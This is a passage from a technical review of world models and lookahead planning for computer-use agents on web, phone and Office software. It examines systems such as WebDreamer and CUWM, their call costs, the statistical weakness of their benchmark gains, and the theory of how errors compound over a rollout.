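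Lookahead also makes the agent evaluate its candidate actions a second time, which might help even without predictions, but both teams found that the predictions themselves helped. When Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the candidates without imagined results, the agent improved only slightly on their shopping tasks. Chae and colleagues' agent solved 36 of 200 WebArena tasks when it scored actions without predictions and 44 with them. The predictions had to be good enough, though. The agent solved only 35 tasks with an untrained GPT-4o-mini as the world model, and 29 with a model the team had trained to write out the whole next page.

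WebDreamer's results fit this. It scored 17.2% on VisualWebArena, slightly below the agent without lookahead, when a 7-billion-parameter model that had not yet been trained for this task predicted the results of actions. The score rose to 21.9% after the team trained that model on 3.1 million interactions, which a program had collected by clicking and typing on web pages more or less at random.

All these numbers come from tests on websites, with models that are now two years old. Later systems kept the procedure but changed the form of the prediction. Guan and colleagues applied the procedure to Word, Excel and PowerPoint, using a world model that produces the next screenshot. *Code2World* (2026) predicts the next screen as web-page code, which a program then turns into an image.

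### Separate scores or a ranking?

WebDreamer scores each candidate action separately. This is simple, but its three-level scale is rather coarse. In the middle of a long task, all the candidates may look reasonable and get 0.5, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Averaging several scores for each candidate breaks some of these ties.

Gu and colleagues also tested the scores on 141 recorded states in which they knew the correct action. With GPT-4o as the world model, the correct action scored at least as high as every wrong alternative in 80.85% of the states. Ties count as successes, so an agent that had to pick one action would probably choose correctly less often.

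The scorer can instead see all the rollouts together and rank them. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared this with WebDreamer's three-level scores on a subset of OSWorld's desktop tasks. Ranking raised the success rate by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points with each of three language models. The subset had fewer than 90 tasks, so each gain amounts to only two or three more successes, and the spread across repeated OSWorld runs in the paper's main experiment was as large as ±2.9 points. It is encouraging that all three models improved, but the true effect could easily be smaller.

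Rankings can depend on the order in which the judge sees the candidates. *EvoRS* (2026), a review of ways to score language model output, describes this problem in pairwise comparisons, though it also describes them as often more stable than absolute scores when the candidates differ subtly. If an agent prefers F12 to the File menu only because F12 came first in the prompt, its preference is no evidence that F12 is the better choice. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on judging generated images, treats consistency across orders as a basic requirement. An agent can check for it by ranking the candidates twice in different orders, which requires an extra call.

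The methods also differ in how many calls to the judge they need. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), separate scoring takes one call per candidate, and the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ranking the whole list takes one call. With five candidates, separate scoring takes five calls and comparing every pair once takes ten.

Separate scores let the agent stop and ask the user when no candidate action reaches a minimum score, whereas a ranking always puts one candidate first, even if every candidate would overwrite the file. These benchmarks don't measure this advantage, which matters for irreversible actions. A sensible design might reject unacceptable candidates first and rank only the rest.

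### How many model calls does each action need?

An agent without lookahead needs one model call per action. With lookahead, it needs one call to propose the m candidates. Each candidate then needs k predictions, k − 1 follow-up actions and one score, which makes 2k calls. The total for each executed action is therefore

C = 1 + 2mk.

If one call ranks all the rollouts, the total is 2 + m(2k − 1) calls. Both formulas assume one rollout per candidate and one follow-up action at each imagined step. If the agent considers m follow-ups at every step, the rollouts branch into a tree with mᵏ endings, and the number of calls grows much faster.

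| Candidates (m) | Horizon (k) | Separate scores | One ranking | Full tree, separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 17 | 79 |
| 5 | 1 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| 5 | 3 | 31 | 27 | 311 |

A 20-step task with three candidates and a horizon of one would thus take 140 calls instead of 20. The wait grows more slowly than the number of calls because the agent can process the candidates in parallel. Each step then takes 2k + 1 rounds of calls, or three when k is 1. That roughly matches WebDreamer, which took two to three times as long as the agent without lookahead.

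*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models that predict in text, says that shallow lookahead takes little computation but can miss later consequences. In Excel, for example, Ctrl+C and Ctrl+X both put a moving dashed border around the selected cells, so the two predicted screens look almost the same. Predicting two steps ahead would show the difference, because pasting after Ctrl+X empties the original cells.

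In the early web experiments, though, looking more steps ahead was seldom the best use of computation. Gu and colleagues had WebDreamer simulate only one step ahead because longer simulations did worse. Chae and colleagues tested an agent that imagined the alternatives at each step but actually executed the moves that took it deeper. Its success rate was 19.6% with three candidates at a depth of three and 20.5% with nine candidates at a depth of one. Part of the problem was that the internal labels of buttons could change when a page reloaded, so a saved plan then pointed to the wrong elements. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well deep search would work with reliable predictions and labels.

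An agent can also look ahead with fewer calls. Mei and colleagues have the world model write a whole rollout in one answer, so each candidate needs only one call however many steps it covers, although the answers are longer. When the next step is obvious, their agent can propose a single action and skip the lookahead.

*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learns during training both to pick the right action and to predict a compressed code for the next phone screen. When the agent runs, the model drops the prediction part and scores all the candidate actions in a single pass, but only when the agent's confidence suggests that the check is worthwhile. Compared with world models that produce whole screens, this cut the delay by up to 98.9% and raised success rates. However, it leaves no predicted screen for a person or a safety check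 to inspect, so a user would not see, for example, that an action was about to erase last year's budget.

### Missing candidates and wrong scores

The procedure can't choose an action the policy didn't propose. If the three candidates in the budget example had been Ctrl+S, the Save icon and the Save command in the File menu, even a perfect world model would have predicted an overwrite for each. The agent could have avoided the overwrite only if the procedure allowed it to reject all three.

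More candidates help only if they include new ideas. In Chae and colleagues' experiments, the success rate rose from 7.1% with one candidate to 17.1% with three and 20.5% with nine. In Mei and colleagues' desktop tests, increasing the number from two to three added between 1.2 and 3.1 percentage points, but increasing it from three to five made almost no difference. How an agent selects its candidates also matters. Chae and colleagues' agent keeps only the three most frequent of 20 samples, so its world model never evaluates a correct idea that appears only once.

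An agent can also reject a good action because the scorer rates it wrongly. To execute a correct action, the policy must propose it and the scorer must then pick it, so the chance of success is the product of the two probabilities. In Chae and colleagues' test, GPT-4o picked the correct action 73% of the time, even with the real results. If a policy included the correct action 80% of the time and the scorer were equally reliable, the agent would choose correctly 0.8 × 0.73 ≈ 58% of the time. If the policy's first proposal were right 60% of the time, the agent would do slightly better by acting on it straight away.

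In practice the scorer has to rely on predictions, which makes scoring harder. Chae and colleagues examined 50 wrong predictions and found that 42% described things that wouldn't be on the real page, such as products the shop didn't sell. In another case, the agent had typed a new search into a box without deleting the old text, and the world model still predicted the results the user wanted. A scorer relying on that prediction would rate the faulty search above clearing the box first, because clearing the box produces no results yet.

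## How can a model predict what desktop software will do next?

A world model for desktop software must express its predictions in a form the agent can use. The web agents of 2024 mostly used short text. Later systems predict a description of the whole next screen, a picture of it, or code that a browser renders as a picture. The form determines which details the agent receives and which mistakes the world model is likely to make.

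### One click in four forms

Suppose column H of the budget workbook contains the July figures, and the agent is considering whether to click the letter H above them. If it does, Excel will select and shade the column. It will also show "H1" in the small box beside the formula bar, show that cell's contents in the bar itself, and display the average, count and sum of the July figures at the bottom of the window.

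| Form | Prediction for the click on H | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text description of the change | "Column H is now selected. Everything else stays the same." | The main effect, in a few words | Positions, appearance and any effect it doesn't mention |
| Text description of the whole next screen | "Excel, Home tab open, columns A to K visible, H selected, cell box H1, sum at the bottom …" | Everything it lists, changed or not | Appearance and most positions; it is also long |
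| Generated image | A new screenshot with column H shaded | Layout, colours and positions | Reliable small text and numbers |
| Code rendered into an image | A web page containing a table with its eighth column shaded | Sharp text and a clear structure | Photographs, detailed icons and the program's exact look |

Guan and colleagues illustrate their system with a click on column H of a spreadsheet. The system predicts, in text, that the column will be selected and highlighted and the rest of the interface will stay the same. That isn't quite right for a column of numbers, because the sum shown at the bottom also changes. The omission matters if the user asked for the July total, but not if the agent only needs to make the column bold. Yu and colleagues also point out that such descriptions contain little spatial or visual detail, which limits their use for working out where to click next.

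A description of the whole next screen can include the sum, and the agent can read it without looking back at the old screenshot. But the world model then has to repeat everything that stayed the same, and each repeated item is another chance for error. This may be why Chae and colleagues' web agent did so badly with full-page predictions. According to *AppDeltaWorld* (2026), MobileDreamer, a world model for phones, instead writes a text sketch of only the elements relevant to the task and their rough layout.

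A generated image of the next screen suits agents that already work from screenshots, and it shows where everything is. But image generators draw letters as shapes and often garble them. *ViMo* (2025), a world model for phone apps, avoids this by covering the text in each screen with placeholders. The image model predicts only where text will appear, and a language model writes the words. These predictions improved agents' accuracy in choosing the next action by 14.07% in relative terms. *AppDeltaWorld* still describes ViMo as costly and weak on dense text and small elements, which suggests it would handle spreadsheets poorly.

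Code avoids garbled letters altogether. In *Code2World*, the prediction has two steps:

Ĉₜ₊₁ = M(oₜ, aₜ, g)

ôₜ₊₁ = R(Ĉₜ₊₁)

The model reads the screenshot, the action and the user's goal, then writes web-page code for the predicted next screen, which a browser renders. *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* (Koh, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces gWorld, a similar system for phones, in sizes of 8 and 32 billion parameters. A single vision-language model writes the code, so it can use both its knowledge of language and its experience with web pages.

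A code-writing model can produce legible text that is wrong, such as a July total it has made up. It also has to simplify anything that isn't text. *GUI-CC* (2026), a benchmark for phone and desktop-style world models used as practice environments, includes a prompt with instructions to replace pictures with text placeholders and draw icons as simple shapes. A placeholder would be little help to an agent that had to crop a photograph on a PowerPoint slide. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) adds that code-based simulations have trouble reproducing complicated site logic when the original source code isn't available. The same problem would arise with Excel, because a web page that looks like a spreadsheet doesn't recalculate values the way Excel does.

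gWorld differs from Code2World in one respect that may matter for safety: it doesn't receive the user's goal. Excel does the same thing whatever the user hopes for, so the goal should be irrelevant to the prediction. It could even bias the model towards predicting success, which may be what happened with the faulty search in Chae and colleagues' tests. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (2026) swapped Code2World for gWorld in a phone agent and found that the success rate changed by between −0.5 and +4.3 percentage points, depending on which model proposed the actions. The two systems differ in other ways as well, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the goal.

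These tests all used phones, as does *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026), which examines how different forms of prediction affect an agent. No form of prediction can supply information that the world model doesn't have. For example, if the July figures continue below the edge of the window, the screenshot doesn't show enough to calculate their sum. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) presents a benchmark of this kind of problem.

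### Simulating the desktop frame by frame

All four forms go straight from the screen before an action to the screen after it. *NeuralOS* (2025) instead simulates a desktop as continuous video, drawing each frame from the pointer's position, the mouse buttons and the keys. A version trained on Excel would use many frames to show the pointer moving to the header of column H, the click, and then the shaded column.

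NeuralOS has two main parts: a recurrent network that tracks the state of the desktop and an image generator that draws each new frame. The recurrent network processes its input in order and carries a fixed-size memory from one frame to the next. Its lower level reads the latest mouse and keyboard input and picks out relevant parts of the previous frame. Its upper level processes the result further and feeds it back to the lower level for the next frame. The image generator then uses the memory and the pointer's position to draw the new frame. The amount of computation per frame stays the same however long the session lasts.

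Unlike a model that receives only the latest screenshot, NeuralOS has a memory, so it can in principle retain what was in a folder after the window has closed. But the memory is a long list of numbers that training has shaped to produce convincing frames, and nothing guarantees that it includes an accurate list of files. *Neural Computers* (2026) explores the same general idea and presents it as a step towards a learned system that might one day act as the computer itself.

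*StateCraft* (Venturoli, Savov and colleagues, October 2026) simulates the file manager of an Ubuntu desktop using an explicit record, which stores each folder or dialog as an entry that lists its contents. When the user acts, a small language model reads the action, the current entry and any related entries, all as text. It then writes the next entry and a list of changes to the record, and a video model draws the frame to match. If the user deletes a file, the language model can add it to the Trash folder's entry before anyone opens that folder.

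The researchers trained NeuralOS on the same recordings and compared the two systems over 240 new sessions of 300 actions each. They used SSIM, which measures how closely two images match in structure and equals 1 when they are identical. For the text in the main pane, StateCraft scored 0.85 and NeuralOS 0.15. No model could guess the names of unseen files, so the researchers supplied the contents of each folder on the first visit. The test therefore measures how well each system remembers and draws those contents.

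In another test, the simulated user left a folder and returned 32 to 512 actions later. StateCraft's second picture of the folder matched its first with a score of about 0.9, even after 512 actions. Most of the systems without a record scored 0.5 to 0.6, and an unrelated but plausible folder would score about 0.5. The test measures only consistency, and a simulator could show the same wrong files both times, so the comparison with real frames is also needed.

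StateCraft is still far from a practical tool for an office agent. It covers one application, and someone has to decide in advance what the record should contain. Its frames are 256 by 192 pixels, and a full-HD screen has about 42 times as many pixels. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* notes that video models need high resolution for precise mouse work. Venturoli and colleagues also aim at simulation rather than planning, so their results don't show whether an agent would choose better actions with such a model.

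### How CUWM predicts Word, Excel and PowerPoint

Microsoft's Computer-Using World Model (CUWM), which Guan and colleagues published in February 2026, is designed to help an agent choose. It combines a text description of the change with a generated image:

Δₜ = f_text(oₜ, aₜ)

ôₜ₊₁ = f_image(oₜ, Δₜ)

The text model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, reads the screenshot and the action and writes a description of the change, Δₜ. The image model, Qwen-Image-Edit, then edits the screenshot to match the description. Most actions in Office change only a small part of the window. Guan and colleagues argue that a model predicting every pixel directly would waste much of its capacity on the parts that stay the same.

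The description is a single paragraph that covers the window from the title bar to the status bar. It lists what changes and marks the other areas as unchanged. A person or a safety check can read it, which is an advantage over an image alone. But the image model never receives the action itself, so if the description lists column G as selected, the image will probably show column G selected even if the agent clicked on column H.

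The training data came from GUI-360°, Mu and colleagues' collection of Office trajectories. Each example contains a screenshot, an action and the screenshot that followed.

| Examples | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 797 | 997 | 1,082 | 2,876 |
| Validation | 40 | 31 | 27 | 98 |
| Test | 119 | 96 | 124 | 339 |

This is a small dataset, even next to the one behind Chae and colleagues' web model.

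GPT-5 described what had changed in each example, given both screenshots and the action. The text model learned to write the same description from the first screenshot and the action alone. The image model learned to reproduce the second screenshot from the first one and a description, with a penalty for every difference in pixels. Training adjusted only a small set of weights added to each model, a common way to adapt a large model with little data.

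### Rewarding a good description

Guan and colleagues then refined the text model with reinforcement learning. The "action" here is the description itself. For each example, the model writes five descriptions, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely. The reward is

R = R_judge − β × R_len, with β = 1.

For R_judge, GPT-5 compares the description with one it wrote earlier. It scores each of eight aspects 0, 0.5 or 1, and the reward uses the weighted average of these scores. The weights range from 0.6 for the navigation area to 1.5 for the main editing area.

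R_len is a penalty for descriptions that are much longer or shorter than GPT-5's. Long ones tend to include changes that never happened, and short ones leave things out. If GPT-5's description has L tokens, there is no penalty between 0.75L and 1.25L. Outside that range, the penalty is the distance from the nearest limit divided by that limit, up to a maximum of 1. With L = 200, the limits are 150 and 250 tokens. A description of 300 tokens loses (300 − 250) / 250 = 0.2, and one of 120 tokens also loses (150 − 120) / 150 = 0.2. At 500 tokens, the penalty reaches 1 and cancels even a perfect score from the judge.

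Some of the judge's points are easy to get. The application's name and the user's action together carry 27.5% of the total weight, and the text model's prompt already contains both. The judge also gives full marks for any area that neither description mentions. These easy points may help explain why the text model scored 0.603 before any training. Training it to imitate GPT-5's descriptions raised the score to 0.683. Reinforcement learning then raised it only to 0.688, even though the reward was much the same as this score.

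On a second measure, reinforcement learning appeared to help somewhat more. An agent chose its next action once from the real screenshot and once from the predicted text alone, and the researchers scored how well the two choices agreed. Details such as the target of a click counted for half of the score, the type of action for a quarter, and the agent's view of whether the task was finished for a quarter. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, agreement rose from 0.499 before training to 0.545 after imitation and 0.564 after reinforcement learning. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from 0.386 to 0.437 and then 0.473. Even after reinforcement learning, the predicted text often led the agent to a different choice, although part of the difference may come from replacing a picture with text.

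### How faithful are the pictures?

Guan and colleagues compared the predicted screenshots with the real ones. PSNR measures pixel-by-pixel error on a logarithmic scale, and higher is better. The text score compares the words that software extracts from the two images, and its maximum is 1.

| Image model | Input besides the current screenshot | PSNR | SSIM | Text score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | The action only | 11.09 | 0.49 | 0.307 |
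| Untrained | Description from the untrained text model | 12.45 | 0.53 | 0.597 |
| Untrained | Description from the trained text model | 12.86 | 0.54 | 0.574 |
| Trained | Description from the trained text model | 14.91 | 0.67 | 0.716 |

The image model does clearly better when given a description of the change than when given only the action. Training the image model brought another large gain, while training the text model by imitation only made little difference to the pictures.

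The absolute scores are less impressive. A PSNR of 14.91 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 18% of the full brightness range, on screens where most pixels should not have changed. A slight shift of the whole picture could cause much of this error, so the images may still be usable. A useful comparison would have been the current screenshot left unchanged, which might score well on these measures without predicting any change. Venturoli and colleagues similarly argue that full-screen PSNR and SSIM can hide wrong content because most pixels belong to fixed parts of the interface.

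Small errors can matter a great deal on a desktop. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), a test of whether models understand desktop changes, points out that a saved and an unsaved file may differ on screen by a single character in the title bar. That character would barely affect the text score. The score also matches words by similarity of meaning, so swapping two digits in a July total would probably lower it very little.

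### The agent test

The main test used the 339 test examples, each one step of a recorded task. The agent received the screenshot, the instruction and a list of the controls on the screen, and proposed five different actions. CUWM predicted the result of each, and the agent picked one of the actions. The agent was prompted to ignore garbled text in the predicted images and was allowed to disregard a prediction that looked unreliable.

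A program then compared the chosen action with the one in the recording. The type of action, its details and the agent's judgment of whether the task was finished all had to match, with a tolerance of 25 pixels for the position of a click. No task ran live, so the agent never faced the consequences of its choices. If it chose Ctrl+B where the recording had a click on the Bold button, it failed that item, although both would have had the same effect in Word. The scores therefore measure agreement with a recording, and a higher score may not mean more completed tasks.

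| Agent | No prediction | Text only | Image only | Image and text | Gain from images, in items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.0% | 41.0% | 41.9% | 41.4% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.6% | 42.8% | 44.2% | 40.9% | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 46.3% | 47.2% | 46.2% | 5 or 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.2% | 40.1% | 40.7% | 36.5% | 5 |

Image predictions helped all four agents. Guan and colleagues describe the gains as 4% for GPT-4o and 8% for Qwen3-VL-8B, which are relative figures. In percentage points, they are 1.6 and 2.9. (GPT-4o's gain falls between five and six items because its score without predictions isn't a whole number of items out of 339, so it is probably an average over several runs.)

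General-purpose image generators did less well. With OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in place of CUWM's trained image model, GPT-4o scored 45.1%, slightly below its score without predictions. Guan and colleagues conclude that agents benefit more from knowing the structure of the next screen, such as whether a menu has opened, than from a precise picture of it. In one of their examples, the task is to add a password to an Excel workbook, and the predicted images lead the agent to the correct button, Protect Workbook. This choice is easy, though, because the button's name already suggests it.

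### Could the gains be chance?

With 339 items and a score near 45%, the standard error of a single score is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 339) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 5.3 points to either side, which is more than any of the four gains. But this isn't quite the right calculation, because each agent answered the same items with and without predictions. In such a paired comparison, an item that is equally hard both times cancels out, and only the items whose result changed matter.

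If b items went from wrong to right and c items from right to wrong, the gain is b − c, and its standard error is about √(b + c). Qwen3-VL-8B gained ten items overall. If 15 improved and 5 got worse, the standard error is 4.5 items, and the gain is probably real. If 35 improved and 25 got worse, it is 7.7 items, and chance could easily explain the gain. Guan and colleagues give only the totals, so a reader can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

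The missing details hardly matter for GPT-4.1-mini, because even two improvements and no losses would be far too few to support a conclusion. Gemini 2.0 Flash might have had five improvements and no losses, but the chance of all five going the same way would still be about 6% if predictions made no difference. All four agents improved, which is some evidence of a real effect, though they were all tested on the same 339 items. The images probably helped a little, perhaps by one or two percentage points on average, but the test is too small to be sure.

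A smaller experiment in the same paper, which ran each set-up six times on 100 randomly drawn items, reversed one result from the main test. GPT-4.1-mini now did better with predicted text (44.7%) than with predicted images (43.2%). Scores typically varied by about one percentage point between runs. That spread reflects only randomness in the models, and a different choice of 100 items could change the scores considerably more.

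### When more information made things worse

All four agents did worse with CUWM's images and text together than with the images alone. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did even worse than with no prediction, each losing about nine items, nearly as many as the best agent gained from images. Across all three image models that Guan and colleagues tried, adding the text lowered the score in eight of twelve comparisons.

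They offer two possible explanations. The text and the image may contradict each other, leaving the agent with no good way to choose between them, or the errors in each may add up. The image model works from the text, so a contradiction usually means that the model failed to draw what the text described. There is no direct evidence for either explanation yet, and sampling error also affects these comparisons.

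The agents' own proposals were a more basic limit. None of Qwen3-VL-8B's five candidates matched the recorded action on 159 of the 339 items. The same happened on 135 items for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 127 for GPT-4o and 115 for GPT-4.1-mini, a range of 34% to 47% across the four agents. An agent was bound to fail on those items whatever CUWM predicted, so Qwen3-VL-8B could have scored at most 53%.

The scores are much higher without the items where the recorded action was unavailable. On the remaining items, image predictions raise GPT-4o's score from 72.9% to 75.5% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 73.4% to 78.9%. These gains are the same extra correct items as before, five or six for GPT-4o and ten for Qwen3-VL-8B, divided by a smaller total. When the recorded action was available, the agents usually chose it without a world model, so there was fairly little for one to improve. Better proposed actions might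 have raised the scores more.

### The mistakes missing from the training data

CUWM is supposed to help an agent avoid bad actions, but its training data contain few of them. Guan and colleagues selected successful trajectories and removed every example in which the screen stayed the same. Some mistakes remain because a successful trajectory can include a detour.

With the unchanged screens removed, every training example shows a visible change. CUWM is therefore likely to predict a change even when an agent clicks a greyed-out button, which usually does nothing. Guan and colleagues suggest that CUWM helps agents stop repeating actions that don't help. To do this for a button that doesn't respond, CUWM would have to predict that nothing will happen, which it hasn't been trained to do.

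The fidelity scores have the same gap because they cover only the recorded actions, for which the real next screenshot exists. In the agent test, usually at least four of the five candidate actions differed from the recorded one, and nobody recorded what those would have done. CUWM could be quite accurate about the right click but unreliable about the wrong ones, and the published scores wouldn't show it. This is a serious weakness for lookahead planning, since the agent needs the predictions to rule out wrong clicks.

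Better training data already exist or are easy to collect. GUI-360° also contains the failed runs that Mu and colleagues left out of their training set. Venturoli and colleagues had a program try out controls in the file manager without a task, and they also kept the actions that had no visible effect. Only 47.7% of their 586,210 training actions visibly changed the state. A similar program could explore Office in a virtual machine.

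### Using a general image generator

By October 2026, image generators had improved enough for one team to skip training a world model. *AutoGUIWorld* (Hunyuan AI Data Team, 2026) uses OpenAI's gpt-image-2 to produce screenshots of Ubuntu, Windows, macOS and the Chrome browser. A language model first plans a whole task, listing each action and the visible change it should cause. A second model looks at the current screenshot and turns the planned change into a detailed instruction. The image generator then edits the screenshot, and the process repeats with the new one.

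This resembles CUWM's division into text and image, but the text here comes from a model with no special training in how the software responds. The advantage is that the system can produce screenshots of engineering, audio or scientific software that nobody on the team has installed. Unlike CUWM, it makes recordings for training agents rather than helping an agent choose during a task. After training on 79,266 steps from these recordings, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved from 33.0% to 40.8% on OSWorld. The pictures were therefore good enough to teach something useful, although the agent's score on OSWorld's Chrome tasks fell from 39.0% to 26.0%.

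A vision-language model checked 42,526 of the desktop steps and flagged 3.04% because the new picture didn't fit the action. After the team removed steps with other faults, such as a click on something that wasn't there, 2.08% of the rest were still inconsistent. Most of these errors involved typing, dragging, scrolling or keyboard commands. In some, the generator invented document text or applied formatting too early.

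The 3% error rate and CUWM's scores measure different things. Guan and colleagues compared each prediction with what Office actually did. The Hunyuan team had no real result to compare with, so their check could only assess whether the picture was plausible. Suppose the planner predicts that pressing Enter in an unfamiliar program saves a form, when it actually submits it. The generator would draw a saved form, and the checker might well accept it. The recordings also almost always end in success, so they contain even less information about mistakes than CUWM's data.

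### What if the predictions were perfect?

CUWM's test can't show how much a better world model would help an agent finish real tasks. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) investigated this by replacing the world model with the real software. On 360 OSWorld tasks, the agent proposed three actions at each step. The system saved the virtual machine, then executed each action, took a screenshot and restored the machine. The agent's language model also served as the judge, choosing an action after seeing the real screenshots. No image-predicting model could show the next screen more accurately than these screenshots.

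The agents and the judge also had a tutorial for each task. People checked 110 of the tutorials by following them, and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the other 250 using web searches. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs, with up to 50 steps per task.

| Language model | Tutorial, no prediction | Text prediction, one step | Real screenshot, one step | Real screenshots, three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
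| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8% | 40.2% | 43.1% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.4% | 54.0% | 57.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.7% | 72.3% |

The real screenshots made almost no difference. The largest gain was 1.3 percentage points, but results for a single set-up varied by up to 4 points between runs. Predicted text, which the same language model produced without special training, lowered the smallest model's score by 6.6 points.

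Predictions did help Qwen3-VL-32B when it had no tutorial. But a good tutorial already shows the agent what to click and often the result, so it supplies much of what a world model would. Many users' tasks have some tutorial online, and writing one takes far less work than building a world model for each program. Nguyen and colleagues also looked at the failures that remained when the judge saw real screenshots of the next screen. Often the judge didn't recognise that the task was finished, or that an action had brought it closer to being finished.

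## How many steps ahead can the predictions be trusted?

In a multi-step rollout, each predicted screen is the input for the next prediction. Suppose the agent in the budget example simulates pressing F12, typing "Budget 2026" and pressing Enter. The real Save As window would open in a folder that already contains a file with that name, but the world model predicts an empty folder. It then predicts that Enter saves a new file, which would be right if the folder were empty. On the real computer, Excel would ask whether to replace the existing file, and the agent would see that question in its next screenshot. A rollout contains no real screenshots, so every later prediction is made as if the new file had been saved.

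### How errors compound

If a world model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then it predicts k steps in a row correctly with probability pᵏ.

| Accuracy per step (p) | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | Longest rollout with at least an 80% chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 22 steps |
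| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 4 steps |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 2 steps |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 1 step |

The independence assumption is only roughly true. Mistakes can cluster, because a world model will probably get many screens wrong in a program that its training data barely covered. If the model is always right in half of all programs and right 80% of the time in the other half, its average accuracy is 90%, but 55% of its ten-step rollouts contain no mistakes, instead of the 35% expected if mistakes were independent. Mistakes can also cause further mistakes. A slightly faulty imagined screen may look unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction less reliable. Some mistakes are harmless, though, such as the wrong colour in a menu that the agent closes straight away.

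### The simulation lemma

The standard bound on the effect of such errors is the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a version for H steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R H + ε_T H(H − 1) / 4

Here V is the total reward a policy can expect on the real software, and V̂ is the total it can expect inside the world model. ε_R is the largest error in the predicted reward for one step. ε_T is the largest error in the predicted next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states. Half of ε_T is the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong states.

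Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the possible error from wrong state predictions. A longer rollout gives the model more chances to go wrong, and each early mistake can affect more of the rewards that follow. The possible error from wrong reward predictions grows only in proportion to the number of steps, because those mistakes don't change what happens next. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same two conclusions from the version of the lemma that discounts later rewards. In imitation learning, errors in copying the expert can also grow with the square of the task's length, for much the same reason.

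If the model puts 5% of the probability on the wrong states and predicts rewards perfectly, the bound is 0.5 out of a possible 5 for five steps and 2.25 out of 10 for ten. For 50 steps it is 61.25, which is useless because the total reward can't exceed 50. Lobel and Parr avoid this by tracking how much the real and predicted distributions of states still overlap. After t steps, the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which gives a tighter bound of about 31.5 for 50 steps.

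That expression is pᵏ again, with p = 1 − ε_T/2. It holds without the independence assumption, but p now has to be the accuracy in the worst possible state. For a task with a single reward at the end, a k-step rollout's estimate of an action's value can therefore be off by at most 1 − pᵏ. When p is 95% and k is 3, this limit is 0.14. An agent comparing two actions could overrate one and underrate the other by this much, and choose an action that is up to 0.29 worse. In the budget example, the values of F12 and the File tab differed by only 0.085.

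The lemma is hard to apply to a real desktop. A deterministic program has only one possible next state, so a world model that makes a single prediction is either completely right or completely wrong. One dialog that the model always gets wrong makes the worst-case bound useless. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also describes a version that uses the average error on the training data, plus a term for how far the agent's behaviour differs from the behaviour that produced those data. That term could be large for a model like CUWM, which learned from successful recordings but has to predict the results of wrong clicks.

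*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better mathematics won't reduce the dependence on the horizon much further, so improvements have to come from how the model learns.

### What language models can predict unaided

R-WoM (retrieval-augmented world model) is meant to make longer rollouts more reliable by giving a language model tutorials to consult. Mei and colleagues first tested what three language models could do without much help.

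| Test | Samples | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the true next state from two | 100 | 77% | 81% | 86% |
| Write a full procedure that matches a tutorial | 40 | 50% | 55% | 65% |
| The same, with retrieved tutorials | 40 | 90% | 85% | 95% |
| Choose which of two attempts is making progress | 98 | 84% | 86% | 87% |

The next-state test follows the one by Chae and colleagues, but the wrong option was the most similar page from the same attempt. Choosing between two options is much easier than generating a screen, because the model is shown the right answer and only has to detect one sign that the other is wrong. Guessing would score 50%. If a model guesses whenever it can't identify the right answer, a score of 77% means it could identify 54% of the answers, and a score of 86% means it could identify 72%. With 100 samples, each score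 has a standard error of about four percentage points.

For the procedure test, each model wrote a plan from the task and the first screen, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the plan matched a tutorial. Mei and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a sharp decline over long horizons. Scores would decline somewhat with length even if the models were equally good at every step. For example, 87% to 92% accuracy per step would give scores of 50% to 65% on a five-step procedure. The tests also differ in more than length, because guessing doesn't help a model write a plan.

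The large improvement with retrieved tutorials is less impressive than it looks, because the answer key also came from the tutorials, so a model could pass by copying the right passage. Nobody executed the plans, so a workable plan might have been marked wrong for using a different menu from the tutorial. The choice of judge mattered less, since GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave scores within five points of Claude's.

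In the progress test, the model compared three screens from a successful attempt with three from a failed one. The screens were real, so the test doesn't show whether a model can recognise progress in screens it has predicted. The model also only had to choose between two attempts, which is easier than deciding whether a single attempt has finished the task. The difficulty of judging a single attempt may explain why Nguyen and colleagues found judges so unreliable at recognising completed tasks.

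### How R-WoM uses tutorials

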